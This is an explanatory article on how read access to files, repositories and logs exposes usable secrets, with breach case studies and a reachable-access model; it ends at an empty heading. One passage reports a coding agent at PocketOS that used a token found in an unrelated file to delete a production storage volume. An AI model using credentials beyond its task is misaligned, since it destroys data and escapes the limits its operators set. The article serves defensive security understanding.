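# How read-only access exposes long-lived secrets

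## Secrets, credentials and read permissions

People and programs log in to online services with secrets, which are values that grant access to whoever holds them. Examples include passwords, private keys and API keys (strings that programs send with their requests to other services). Organisations tend to give out permission to read files, settings and records more freely than permission to change them, because reading seems harmless. But many of those files, settings and records contain secrets, and a reader who finds one can do whatever it permits, including things the reader's own account isn't allowed to do.

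In October 2026 an attacker used a leaked key to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which programs call many companies' AI models. On 27 May the project had published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The file was in a public code repository, which anyone can read but only the project's members can change. The team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers, triggered the malicious release on 21 October with one stolen token and approved it with another, according to The Vanguard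 USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Users downloaded that release about 49,000 times. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's own account, traces the whole attack to the file published in May.

### What makes a value a secret

A credential is whatever a caller presents to prove its right to access a service. Most of the secrets relevant here are bearer credentials, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them. A password is not enough on its own if the service also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

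A 2016 breach at the ride-hailing company Uber turned on this difference. According to the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC, intruders entered engineers' GitHub accounts with passwords that other companies' breaches had exposed. Uber did not require a second proof, so the password was enough. In a private repository the intruders found an access key in plain text, and with it they downloaded, among other records, 25.6 million names and email addresses. (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, a study of keys exposed on websites, describe the code as public. The FTC's version is the more detailed one, and it makes the case more instructive: the key lay where only people with permission to read the repository could see it.)

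A string can look like a secret without being one. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for secrets in code that looks for both a recognisable format and a real connection to authentication or secure communication. A database address in a manual, with the words "username" and "password" in place of real values, has the format but doesn't give access to the database.

Whether a Google API key counts as a secret can depend on what Google lets it do. Researchers at Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked keys, left more than three million Google keys out of a count of live secrets because they worked only for Maps and other services the researchers considered harmless. Cybernews' *Hackers have it too easy* quotes them as saying that a Maps key in public code "is not a secret in the first place". They did count Google keys that open Gemini, Google's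 AI model, because a stranger can use one to run up charges on the owner's bill.

Secrets also differ in whether they expire. A static key, or long-lived credential, works until someone revokes or replaces it. A service issues short-lived credentials on request, and they expire by themselves, usually within minutes or hours. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, lets users set any expiry date on a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed web link that opens stored files. A token set to expire in thirty years is effectively a static key. Microsoft (2023) recommends that tokens expire within an hour.

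### Exposed, valid, broad and long-lived

News reports of a "leaked key" usually conflate four properties that can change independently. A secret is exposed if someone the owner did not mean to give it to can read it. It is valid if the service that issued it still accepts it. Its scope is the actions it allows and the resources it gives access to, and its lifetime is the time until it expires on its own.

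Microsoft's AI researchers put a link containing a SAS token in a public GitHub repository so that readers could download image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files, and allowed its holder to overwrite and delete files as well as read them. The token first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021, but on 6 October 2021 someone extended it to October 2051. Without that extension, the token would already have expired when Wiz found the link in June 2023.

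Many exposed keys no longer work. Demir and colleagues searched the landing pages of about ten million websites and tested candidate keys with harmless calls to the services that had issued them. Of 1,515 candidate Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys, 283 worked. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to correctly formatted keys that had already been revoked or replaced.

A valid key can also give very little access. Demir and colleagues traced 119 working GitHub tokens to the repositories each could reach, and the number ranged from 0 to 3,496 per token. Owners can be wrong about how much access a token gives. One developer, who makes firmware for radio transmitters used in drones and toys from many manufacturers, told the researchers that an exposed token could only read public repositories. The developer then checked and found that it had full access.

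Deleting a published file reduces the number of people who can still read the key in it, but the key stays valid, and anyone who copied it earlier can keep using it. The most damaging mistake is to treat deletion as a repair. LiteLLM made this mistake, and it is common. After Demir and colleagues warned website owners, about half of the exposures disappeared within two weeks, while only about a quarter of the keys stopped working.

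The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a similar gap in May 2026, after a contractor published administrative keys to its AWS accounts in a public repository. Some of the keys still worked for about 48 hours after researchers notified the agency and the repository went offline, according to Techzine's *U.S. cybersecurity agency leaks GovCloud keys on GitHub*. CISA said it had no indication that sensitive data was compromised.

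### How a service decides a request

When a request arrives, a service first checks the credential that came with it to establish who is asking. It then looks for a rule that lets this identity perform this action (read, write, delete) on this resource (a file, a database, a repository). Most systems refuse the request unless a rule allows it. Rules can also carry conditions. For example, a SAS token can be restricted to certain network addresses and hours.

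Suppose an auditor's account can read every file in a company's repository but can't change anything. If the auditor sends a request to alter the customer database, the service rejects it. The auditor then finds, in a configuration file, the key for the account that deploys the company's software, and sends the same request with that key. The service identifies the sender as the deployment account, which is allowed to change the database, and makes the change. Every check has worked as designed, and the activity log names the deployment account instead of the auditor's.

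A private key in the CISA contractor's public repository followed this pattern. It belonged to a GitHub app, a program with its own identity, which had full access to all the code repositories of one CISA organisation on GitHub. Dylan Ayrey, who created the secret-scanning tool TruffleHog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that a holder of the key could read every repository, including private ones, hijack the systems that build and test the software, and change the rules that protect the code from unwanted changes. Anyone who could view the contractor's repository could have used the key to send requests as that app.

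Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. For SAS tokens, Microsoft advises users to limit both the resources a token covers (to a single file, for example) and the operations it allows (to reading only or writing only). An account with "read-only access to everything" limits the operations but not the resources. Even a read-only version of the Microsoft researchers' token would have let strangers copy the private backups, in which Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services and secret keys. Microsoft concluded that the incident had put no other internal service at risk. Neither company reports whether those passwords still worked, so although the backups are good evidence of what a reader could have collected, they are weak evidence of what a reader could have done with it.

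It is understandable that read-only access became a default nobody has to justify. An account that cannot write cannot wipe a database by accident or install malware, and it leaves the system unchanged. Auditors, monitoring programs and support staff need to read a lot and change nothing, so "read everything" is an easy permission to approve. The HTTP standard, which governs web requests, also uses the word "safe" for request methods that are essentially read-only.

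When what a read-only account can read contains only information, the worst outcome is disclosure, which can still be serious, as it was for Uber's customers. A usable secret in that material extends the account's reachable access beyond its listed permissions, because reachable access consists of the account's own permissions and those of every usable secret it can read.

### Metadata, data and encryption at rest

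Cloud platforms generally divide read permissions into two kinds. A metadata read permission allows a caller to list resources or see their settings, such as who owns a storage container and whether it is open to the public. A data read permission allows a caller to see the contents of a file, object, record or secret. For example, in a secret store, a service that holds secrets and gives them to authorised callers, one permission allows a caller to list the names of the secrets and another allows a caller to read their values.

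Metadata reads deserve scrutiny as well as data reads, because developers sometimes type passwords into settings. Metadata can also make a resource look safer than it is. The settings of Microsoft's storage account marked it as private the whole time that the public link gave access to it. An administrator could not have found the token by listing resources either, because, as Wiz explains, the user's browser creates this type of token and Azure keeps no record of it.

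Encryption at rest means that a service stores data in scrambled form, which can be read only with an encryption key. Whether it stops someone with read access depends on who may use the key, though administrators often cite it as a reason not to worry about who can read a storage container. In one common arrangement, automatic decryption, the service uses the key on behalf of every caller who has permission to read the data. In the other, the caller also needs permission to use the key, which an administrator grants separately from read permission.

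Suppose the same auditor can read every file in a storage container, including a backup that contains a database password. If the container decrypts files automatically for anyone with read permission, the auditor receives the password in clear text. The encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, but not against an account with read access. If the container requires a separate decrypt permission that the auditor lacks, the password stays unreadable. Both containers are encrypted at rest, so knowing that a container is encrypted at rest isn't enough to determine whether read access exposes its secrets.

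According to the FTC's complaint, Uber stored sensitive personal information "in clear, readable text" until at least November 2016. Encryption with automatic decryption would have answered that criticism but probably done little to hinder the intruders, because the storage service accepted their keys. The FTC documented that the key an intruder used in May 2014 had administrative privileges over all the data in the store. A separate decrypt permission would have helped only if Uber had withheld it from that key. Such a permission also protects only the stored copy. If a program that can decrypt a password writes it to a log or configuration file, anyone who can read that file can read the password.

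### Agents, tool calls and context

Some accounts with read permissions now belong to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file readers, command shells and web services. The model writes a request, and the software around it executes the request. The result enters the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step, so the agent can then use any key in a file it has opened. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder says in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* that an agent there found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a production storage volume, although the company had created the token only to manage web domains.

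## What a reader gains from the keys it finds

An access review usually lists the permissions that administrators have granted to each account. Reachable access is a longer list, and working it out takes several passes. Start from the granted permissions and look for every secret the account can read with them. Drop the secrets that no longer work and those the reader cannot use from where it stands, then add the permissions of the rest. The new permissions may open other files with more secrets in them, so repeat the search from the longer list until a pass adds nothing. Written with sets:

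A₀ = G

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ ⋃ { P(s) : s ∈ S, s is valid, and s is readable and usable under Aₙ }

R = the first Aₙ for which Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ

R is the reachable access, and G is the set of permissions that administrators have granted to the account. Each entry in G names an identity, an action and a resource, for example "the review account may read the repository". S is the set of all secrets, wherever they are stored, and P(s) is the set of permissions that a service gives to anyone who presents the secret s. The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and ⋃ joins the sets P(s) of all the secrets that meet the conditions after the colon. A secret must be valid, readable and usable. It is readable if some identity in Aₙ can see it in clear text, and usable if the reader can meet any other condition for signing in with it, such as sending the request from a particular network.

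The passes must end, because there are finitely many secrets and every pass that adds anything uses at least one secret for the first time. The order of reading doesn't matter, because reading one secret never removes the ability to read another. Each entry has to name an identity because services do not combine the permissions of different identities. For example, if one account can fetch an encrypted file and another can use the encryption key, a storage service that requires the same caller to have both permissions refuses both accounts.

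### A review account with one repository

In an invented example, a company's review account can read only one code repository. A developer once committed a static key there and later deleted it, but the key remains in the repository's history. It belongs to a backup program's account, which can read one storage bucket (a container for files). The bucket holds a state file, the record that the infrastructure tool Terraform keeps of the systems it manages. State files can include passwords, and this one contains the customer database password and an administrator's access key to the company's cloud account. All three secrets are valid and work from any network, and the company has no others.

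| Pass | Secrets that become usable | Granted access | Reachable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Read one repository | Read one repository |
| 1 | The backup account's static key | Read one repository | Also read one bucket |
| 2 | The database password and the administrator's access key | Read one repository | Also read and change customer records, and do anything in the cloud account |
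| 3 | None | Read one repository | No change, so the calculation stops |

In two passes, the review account goes from being able to read one repository to having full control of the cloud account, while the column an access review would show never changes. Checking the accounts one at a time wouldn't reveal much either, because the review and backup accounts can only read, and the administrator has the powers an administrator needs.

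If the company revokes the backup account's key, the review account can again reach only one repository. An employee who can read the bucket directly can still reach everything in the table's third row, so the company has to calculate reachable access separately for each reader.

Research on the same kind of loop mostly concerns people's logins. *Heat-ray*, a Microsoft paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), studies "identity snowball attacks", in which an attacker takes over one computer, uses the accounts of the people logged in there to take over other computers on which those people are administrators, and repeats the process. The paper represents this as an attack graph, in which an arrow from one machine, account or user group to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. The attacker can therefore gain control of anything reachable by following the arrows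 from the first computer.

They built the graph from eight and a half days of records from one organisation with 197,631 machines. Of 1,000 machines they picked at random, 981 could lead an attacker to more than 1,000 others. One simple rule they tried was to remove administrative rights from the 167 groups that combined many members with rights on many machines, but 503 of the 1,000 could still lead to that many others. Their own method, which weighed each change by its effect on the whole graph, reduced the number to 41. So the size of a grant was a poor guide to how much it contributed to the danger. The study covers one organisation, and logged-in sessions with administrative rights rather than stored keys, so its numbers don't carry over to read-only accounts.

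Cloud tools have been slow to adopt this approach. *SkyEye* (2025) reviews common tools for analysing AWS permissions and finds that they typically check one identity at a time, and so underestimate what an attacker can reach by combining several. *Rethinking Identity Risk Through Attack Paths*, in Today's General Counsel, reports a similar complaint from the security company SpecterOps about auditors' access graphs, which show which users have access to which resources.

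### Limits on the first session

An administrator could restrict the review account's session further with either of two AWS tools. A session policy limits one temporary session, and a permissions boundary caps what one user or role can do. (A role is an identity that other accounts can take on temporarily.) Neither tool grants permissions. AWS allows a session only what both the role's own policy and the session policy allow. If G is the set of permissions the role's policy grants and L is the set the limit allows, the session starts with G ∩ L.

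The found keys come in after that step. The reader ends up with

(G ∩ L) ∪ P(s₁) ∪ P(s₂) ∪ …

whereas the administrator probably expected

(G ∪ P(s₁) ∪ P(s₂) ∪ …) ∩ L

AWS treats a request signed with the backup account's key as coming from the backup account, so the limit on the reviewer's session doesn't apply. In the worked example, a read-only session policy would change nothing, since the review account could already only read. A limit on the first session helps only if it stops the session from reading the place where the first key is stored.

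Google's equivalent has the same gap. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* describes a company that wants to let a customer read one bucket. The company creates a token for a service account (an identity for programs) that can open all its buckets, then attaches a boundary that limits the token to the customer's bucket. If that bucket contained a static key for another account, the customer could sign in with the key, and the boundary would not limit that access because it applies only to the token. According to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*, boundaries work only for its storage service and only on one type of access token, so the company could not put one on a database password even if it knew where the password was.

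Some limits still apply to a found key because administrators attach them to a whole account or to the resources themselves. AWS applies a service control policy to every request made by any identity in an account. If such a policy forbids deleting backups, even the administrator's key in the example cannot delete them. A resource control policy limits what any caller, inside or outside the organisation, can do to the organisation's resources. P(s) in the formula already includes these limits, because they reduce what the key permits. They do not affect a key to another company's service.

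Recent work on AI agents has the same limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that when each agent in a chain passes on no more authority than it received, the possible damage never grows along the chain. An attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain can therefore do no more harm than that agent's share of authority allows. The proof covers only authority that agents pass to one another, so it doesn't cover a key that an agent finds in a file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explicitly excludes credentials missing from the declared deployment, even though its design treats the model and everything the model reads as potentially hostile. This exclusion is a reasonable way to get a provable result, but it leaves out secrets that nobody remembers storing.

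### Escalation and the confused deputy

Security engineers usually use "privilege escalation" to mean that an account uses its permissions to give itself more. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example from IAM (identity and access management), AWS's permission system. A department's administrator may create and change roles in that department but may not modify its own role, and only another department may read a certain bucket. Someone who has stolen the administrator's credentials creates a new role, gives it broad permissions, signs in as that role, deletes the policy protecting the bucket and reads the files. This attack changes the company's access rules, and the activity log should show the new role and the deleted policy.

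A reader who uses a found key gains another identity's permissions without changing any policy, so a search of the logs for changed permissions finds nothing. Taking on a role also gives a caller another identity's permissions without a policy change, but each role has a trust policy naming the identities that may take it on, so an administrator can see the connection in the settings. *CloudLens* (2024) models a cloud account as a list of short records, each stating that one identity has a certain permission over another identity or a resource, with a longer type of record for permissions to add records. Describing the worked example would also require a record that a certain file contains a certain identity's key. No policy contains that fact, so someone has to look inside the file to learn it.

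Shevrin and Margalit's program comes closest to the loop for reachable access, because it keeps a growing list of identities whose credentials the attacker holds. It can find chains of up to five steps in accounts with hundreds of resources in under a minute. But it treats reading only as a goal, never as a step towards something else, because Shevrin and Margalit assume the attacker already knows which resources exist. Such an attacker would know the names of files and buckets, but not the passwords inside them. In the worked example, the program could report that the backup account can read the bucket, but it would not continue the chain to the administrator's key.

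Their problem is also harder because a new policy can forbid some actions while allowing others. An attacker may have to give up one permission to gain another, so the program must search through different orders of steps. Reachable access needs no such search because it only ever grows, but it is incomplete once a reader obtains a key that can change permissions. R includes the administrator's right to edit policies but not whatever the reader could do after editing them.

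The confused deputy is a different problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to alter those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the operating system let it overwrite the file because the compiler was allowed to write there.

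The user at Tymshare never held a credential for the billing file. The compiler did the damage on the user's behalf, because it had authority from both the user and its own licence and could not keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand over an object that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it, so the compiler would use only the user's authority for the user's output. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

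That remedy doesn't help with a found key, because the reader sends the request directly instead of through a program acting for them. The two problems can combine, though. An outsider who tricks a privileged program into revealing a key needs the trick only once, and can then use the key without the program.

### Hard cases

An expired key fails the test of validity and adds nothing, even if it once belonged to an administrator. A short-lived credential counts until it expires, which can be long enough to matter because a reader with a one-hour token for the bucket can copy the administrator's static key and keep using that key for years. A calculation made the next day would leave out this continued access unless it included the copied key in the starting set.

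A key that works only from one network adds nothing for a reader outside that network. It can become usable later if another secret lets the reader log in to a machine inside the network, so the formula tests usability again on each pass. A key can also be partly usable. In one example policy from AWS, a user can list all the account's buckets after an ordinary sign-in but can open the confidential one only after giving a second proof of identity. Someone who found only that user's access key could list the buckets but not read the confidential files.

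Encrypted text counts as unreadable if the reader lacks permission to decrypt it. It also needs to be checked again on each pass, because a key found later may grant that permission.

A read-only key passes all the tests and is easy to underestimate. In the worked example, the backup account's key could not change any files, but the review account needed it to reach the administrator's key. Whether a read-only key matters depends on what else it can be used to read, which nobody can tell from the key's permissions alone.

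### When an identifier becomes a secret

The definition is hardest to apply to a value that was harmless when its owner published it. Google's API keys are the clearest case. In February 2026 Truffle Security published Leon's report on them, *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Google uses the same key format to identify a customer's project for billing, as in Google Maps, and to give callers access to Gemini. For years it told developers they could safely put the billing keys in the code of public web pages, where any visitor can see them.

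By default, a new key works for every service switched on in its project. If a colleague later switches on Gemini, the key on the public web page starts to work for Gemini too, and Leon reports that Google sent no warning or email. A stranger who copies the key can then read files the owner uploaded to Gemini, use up the owner's quota and run up charges.

Truffle Security searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys in this position. One had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. The researchers used that key to request Gemini's list of models, and the request succeeded.

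This test shows that Gemini accepted the key, but not that the key gave access to anything private. Some of the 2,863 usable keys may belong to projects with no files in Gemini. The report also recommends Truffle Security's own scanner. Still, Google's response supports the main finding. Google called the behaviour intended in November 2025, reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December after seeing examples from its own websites, and classed it as a privilege escalation in January 2026. It began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini and said that new keys from its AI Studio tool would work only for Gemini by default. Leon had seen no concrete fix for the underlying cause by the time the report appeared.

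Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the report the next day, pointed out how easily an owner can do this by accident. The key and the people who could read it stayed the same, but P(s) grew, so every visitor to the web page gained reachable access that nobody had granted them. A company therefore cannot decide once and for all which strings are secrets.

A calculation of reachable access can therefore be out of date within hours. *SkyEye* gives the example of temporary permissions that an account holds only while the company is deploying software, which a check at any other time would miss. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, followed the permissions of program accounts in a large system on Microsoft's Azure over time and found that some patterns of escalation were visible only across a series of checks.

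### What the measure leaves out

Reachable access measures what is possible, not how likely it is. Dunagan and colleagues found that almost any machine could start a large attack, but wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet launched one inside a large company's network. They had assumed that people would keep logging in to the same machines, which they acknowledged was the worst case. They also tried the opposite assumption, that no login would be repeated and each one gave an attacker only a moment's opportunity. In the median of 100 simulated attacks, the attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day, so the result did not depend on the worst-case assumption.

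Shevrin and Margalit make a similar choice when they assume that the attacker knows everything about the company's resources. They concede that an attacker without that knowledge is less likely to succeed, but the permissions exist either way. This is a sensible way to decide what access to grant, because a reviewer cannot know who will hold the account next year or how carefully they will search. It is a poor way to predict losses, because an old commit that nobody has opened since 2019 counts as much in R as a password on the first page of the instructions.

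The measure also leaves out influence over other people and programs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, or get another agent to act by sending it material to read. Neither route involves a secret, so R would be too small for such an agent.

Instructions don't reduce R either. A company might tell its reviewers never to use a key they find, and most would obey, but the key would still work for one who didn't. Jarmak (2026) makes this point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* about an incident in which a coding agent could reach both a database and its recovery data: the possible damage depends on what the agent can do, and a warning in its instructions doesn't reduce it.

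Finally, R is a list, and a longer list isn't necessarily worse. A key to 500 empty test databases adds more entries than a key to the one database with customers' records. To account for this, *Bounded Agents* has the operator give each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 in advance. The scores make two accounts easier to compare, but an operator who doesn't know that a bucket contains an administrator's key will probably score the bucket too low.

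## Secrets in code repositories and their history

In the worked example, the first key found with the review account was in a repository from which a developer had already deleted it. This can happen because Git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their code, keeps saved versions in the repository along with the project's current files. Hosting services such as GitHub and GitLab keep a shared copy of each team's repository.

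### Three commits and one key

Developers call a saved version a commit. Git's introductory guide explains that Git takes a snapshot of all the files for each commit and, for any file that hasn't changed, stores a link to the copy it already has. Many older tools instead record a list of changes to each file. According to *Git's Core Data Model*, a commit also contains a message, the author's name, the time and the ID of its parent, the commit before it. Git calculates each ID from the contents it identifies, so different contents get a different ID, and it never alters a commit or a stored file after creating it.

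Suppose a developer writes a backup script and puts the storage service's static key in a settings file, then decides two commits later that the key shouldn't be there.

| Commit | Parent | What the developer did | Settings file in this snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Added the script and the settings file | Contains the key |
| B | A | Corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions | Contains the key (a link to the copy saved with A) |
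| C | B | Removed the key from the settings file | Does not contain the key |

A branch is only a name for a commit. Here the branch "main" points to C, so someone who opens the project on the hosting service's website sees C's files and no key. But C contains B's ID and B contains A's, so anyone who can read the repository can go back to A and open the settings file as it was that day. This is how Git is meant to work, since people use it to return to earlier versions. According to the guide, it is hard to make Git erase anything.

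To remove the key from the history, the developer has to replace the commits, starting with a new commit A′ that doesn't contain the key. A′ has different contents and so a different ID, but B still contains the ID of A. The developer therefore has to create B′ with A′ as its parent, then C′, and then move "main" to C′. Tools can do this for thousands of commits at once. The original A, B and C still exist afterward, and two of them still contain the key.

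### Who can still open the old commits

Anything that still points to an old commit keeps that commit, and all the commits before it, reachable. Teams use tags, another kind of name for a commit, to mark releases. If the developer had tagged B as version 1.0, the tag would still lead to B and then to A after "main" moved. A colleague's branch that started from B would do the same, so the developer has to rewrite every branch and tag whose history includes the key.

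Changes to the shared copy don't reach a clone, which is a copy of the repository on another computer. A clone normally includes the whole history. A colleague with an old clone can also accidentally bring the key back by uploading work based on commit B.

A fork is a copy of a repository that the hosting service keeps under another account, so that the account's owner can work on the code without permission to change the original. Rewriting the original's history does not change the fork. GitHub also stores a repository and its forks together, so a person who can read one of them can sometimes open a commit from another if they have the commit's ID.

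When no branch or tag points to a commit, Git deletes it from the developer's own computer after some weeks, but a hosting service decides when to delete its own copy. GitHub may keep showing the commit to anyone who has its ID and permission to read the repository, and old links in emails and chat messages contain these IDs. If the commit was part of a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes), GitHub keeps its own pointer to it, which the repository's owner cannot delete. GitHub's support staff can remove both the commit and the pointer on request, but they generally decline if replacing the credential would solve the problem.

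Deleting the whole repository can also leave copies of the key behind. On GitHub, deleting a private repository also deletes its private forks, but the forks of a public repository survive. Clones survive in both cases. Revoking the key makes any remaining copies useless.

### What a token for one repository returns

Suppose an administrator gives a supplier a read-only token for this repository alone. This is a careful grant by the usual standards, because it limits both the resource and the operation. But the supplier can still download A, B and C at once, along with everything else that any branch or tag leads to. If the repository has 400 files and 5,000 commits, the supplier gets every retained version of each file, plus deleted files, although the administrator probably pictures only the 400 files on the project's front page.

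GitHub's permission to read a repository's contents covers files, commits and branches together, and an administrator cannot limit it to one folder or to the newest snapshot. Build systems often download only the newest snapshot because it is faster, but the same token can also fetch older commits. A team that wants to hide one folder from some readers has to move it to a separate repository, and the folder's old versions stay in the original repository's history.

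### Build secrets that readers cannot see

Hosting services also hold secrets outside the repository's files. A build system, which tests and publishes the software when someone commits a change, needs keys for tasks such as uploading the finished product. On GitHub, an administrator can save these keys in the repository's settings. GitHub's website and programming interface then show each key's name and the date it was last changed, but never its value, so the supplier's read-only token can't be used to retrieve the keys.

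GitHub gives a build secret's value to a job when the job runs, if the job's instructions ask for it. Those instructions are files in the repository, so anyone who can write to the repository can use most of its build secrets however they like, unless an administrator requires someone else's approval first. Read-only access doesn't allow this, as the people who approve such access expect. GitLab, by contrast, shows the values of build variables to a project's maintainers in its settings by default, although an administrator can choose to hide them.

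A program that receives a secret can also leak it through its logs. People who can read a repository can often open the logs of its build jobs. GitHub blanks out exact copies of a saved secret in those logs but can miss one that the job has reformatted. Ordinary service logs can contain secrets too. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) disclosed that the internal logs of npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, contained users' access tokens and a small number of passwords in plain text, because the logging software had recorded what users sent when they signed in. GitHub found that only its employees could have read the logs, and it deleted them.

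### Why developers put keys in private code

People still commit keys when a safer place exists, mainly because it is convenient. A program needs its key wherever it runs, which could be the developer's laptop, a colleague's laptop and a test server. Each of these already gets the program's files from the repository, so a key in the settings file arrives with them. The alternative is to set up a secret store and give each person and machine access to it, even for a script that someone may expect to use for only a week.

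Private repositories can also expose secrets, though many developers assume they are safe. The private setting only controls who has access now. A team may later hire a contractor, connect an outside service or publish the project, and the new access includes the history.

Example configurations also lead developers to commit keys. Documentation often shows a key typed directly into a settings file because that is the shortest working example, and instructions for connecting tools to AI agents often do the same. A developer copies the example, replaces the placeholder with a real key and commits the file. Git can ignore files that the developer lists in advance, but listing a file has no effect once it is in the repository.

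Sometimes a program writes the key into a file, such as a saved recording of a test's requests to a web service or a notebook that stores a program's output next to its code. A developer who commits the whole folder commits the key as well. In 2022, an attacker found usable keys in private repositories belonging to GitHub and Heroku. Neither company has explained in its account of the attack how the keys got there.

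### Heroku, Travis CI and npm, 2022

Heroku, which Salesforce owns, runs customers' web applications. Many customers had connected it to GitHub so that it could fetch their code. For each of these customers, GitHub had issued Heroku an OAuth token, a key that lets an outside service act on a user's account without the user's password.

Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* traces the theft of customers' OAuth tokens to an archived private repository of Heroku's source code. The attacker obtained a machine account's token there and used it on 7 April to enter a database and download the OAuth tokens. Heroku believed the attacker had read the repository through a third-party service with access to it, but could not establish which one.

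The attacker began using the OAuth tokens the next day. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the attacker listed the organisations each user belonged to, chose some as targets, listed their private repositories and cloned a few. The attacker read only repository metadata for some customers, but copied repository contents from dozens of organisations. GitHub thought the attacker was probably searching the copies for secrets that would give access to other systems. All of this listing and cloning needed only read permission, whatever else the tokens allowed.

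npm was one of those organisations. Some of its private repositories contained AWS access keys, and the attacker used one to enter npm's systems at AWS. From there, according to GitHub, the attacker copied a database backup from April 2021 with the descriptions of all private packages. The backup also contained an archive from 2015 with the usernames, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords) of about 100,000 users. The attacker also took the private packages of two organisations. GitHub checked every version of every package and was confident that the attacker had not altered any of them.

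The attacker went through the loop for reachable access three times. The machine account's token gave access to the database, the OAuth tokens in the database gave access to npm's repositories, and the AWS key in those repositories gave access to npm's storage. The machine account's token and the AWS key both came from private repositories. GitHub first noticed the campaign on 12 April, when it detected someone using the AWS key on npm's production systems. Until then, the attacker had been reading repositories with valid tokens, which is hard to tell apart from Heroku's normal activity.

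GitHub said it did not store the tokens in a usable form, so the attacker could not have taken them from its systems. GitHub only has to recognise a token, which it can do with a scrambled copy. Heroku had to present the token to GitHub, so it needed to be able to recover the original. Each service a customer connects to a repository may therefore add another database from which someone can steal tokens that grant read access.

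Read access can also expose build secrets. On the day of the token theft, the attacker also downloaded a Heroku database of settings for customers' automated tests and trial versions of their applications, which often include keys. Heroku did not detect this until 16 May. Even a service that never displays a saved value has to store it where a running job can retrieve it.

Travis CI, a service that builds and tests customers' code, disputes part of this history. GitHub said with "high confidence" that the attacker had stolen tokens issued to both Heroku and Travis CI and used them to download private repositories. Travis CI's *SECURITY BULLETIN* agrees that the attacker took a key from Heroku that connected the two services, but says this key could not open customers' repositories and reports no evidence that anyone had entered one. Consensys (2022), a blockchain software company affected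 by the campaign, repeats GitHub's version in its timeline, so it doesn't independently confirm it. GitHub's account deserves more weight on which tokens were used, because GitHub could see which ones its servers had accepted. But GitHub did not publish download counts for each service, so the share that involved Travis CI's tokens is unknown.

### Red Hat Consulting, 2025

Red Hat sells open-source software to businesses, and the consultants who help customers install it shared work in a private GitLab instance on the company's own servers. In its *Security update*, Red Hat confirmed that an outsider had entered this instance and copied some data. It said the instance held material from consulting projects, which might include project specifications, example code, internal messages and limited business contact details. It also said it had no reason to believe that the intrusion affected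 its other products. The statement contains nothing about credentials, the amount of data copied or how the intruder got in.

The attackers, who called themselves Crimson Collective, claimed far more. SecurityWeek's *Red Hat Confirms GitLab Instance Hack, Data Theft* reports that they claimed to have taken 570 gigabytes of compressed data from 28,000 private repositories, including credentials and reports on customers' systems. They also claimed to have used this material to enter customers' infrastructure. Red Hat did not address that claim, and SecurityWeek notes that extortion groups often exaggerate to make victims pay.

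Official warnings differ in how firmly they say the breach exposed credentials. The headline of Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Hackers (The Crimson Collective) use leaked authentication tokens to access customer systems* (2025) presents the attackers' claim as fact, but the text says only that the reports "may include" tokens and keys, and it cites the attackers for the claim that they were used. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, told its members in a *Cybersecurity Alert* that the breach exposed authentication tokens. It doesn't explain how it established this, and its figures for the size of the theft match the attackers' own. Some stolen files probably contained credentials, given what consultants write down when they set up a customer's systems, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any of them worked.

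Red Hat's early description was incomplete in another respect. CyberScoop's *Red Hat confirms breach of GitLab instance, which stored company’s consulting data* quotes the company as saying the instance "typically does not house sensitive personal data" and that it had found none so far. The carmaker Nissan later disclosed that the stolen data included the names, addresses and phone numbers of 21,000 customers of one of its Japanese sales companies. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Confirms Impact From Red Hat Data Breach* dates the intrusion to late September, about a week before Red Hat announced it. GitHub made a similar correction in 2022. In April it believed the npm attacker had taken no user account data, but in May it reported that data from the 100,000 accounts had been stolen.

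Because nobody outside could tell which files contained live keys, the Belgian centre advised organisations to revoke and replace every credential they had shared with Red Hat. The advice was sound, but it meant that customers had to replace keys without knowing whether anyone had stolen them.

### When the readers are already trusted

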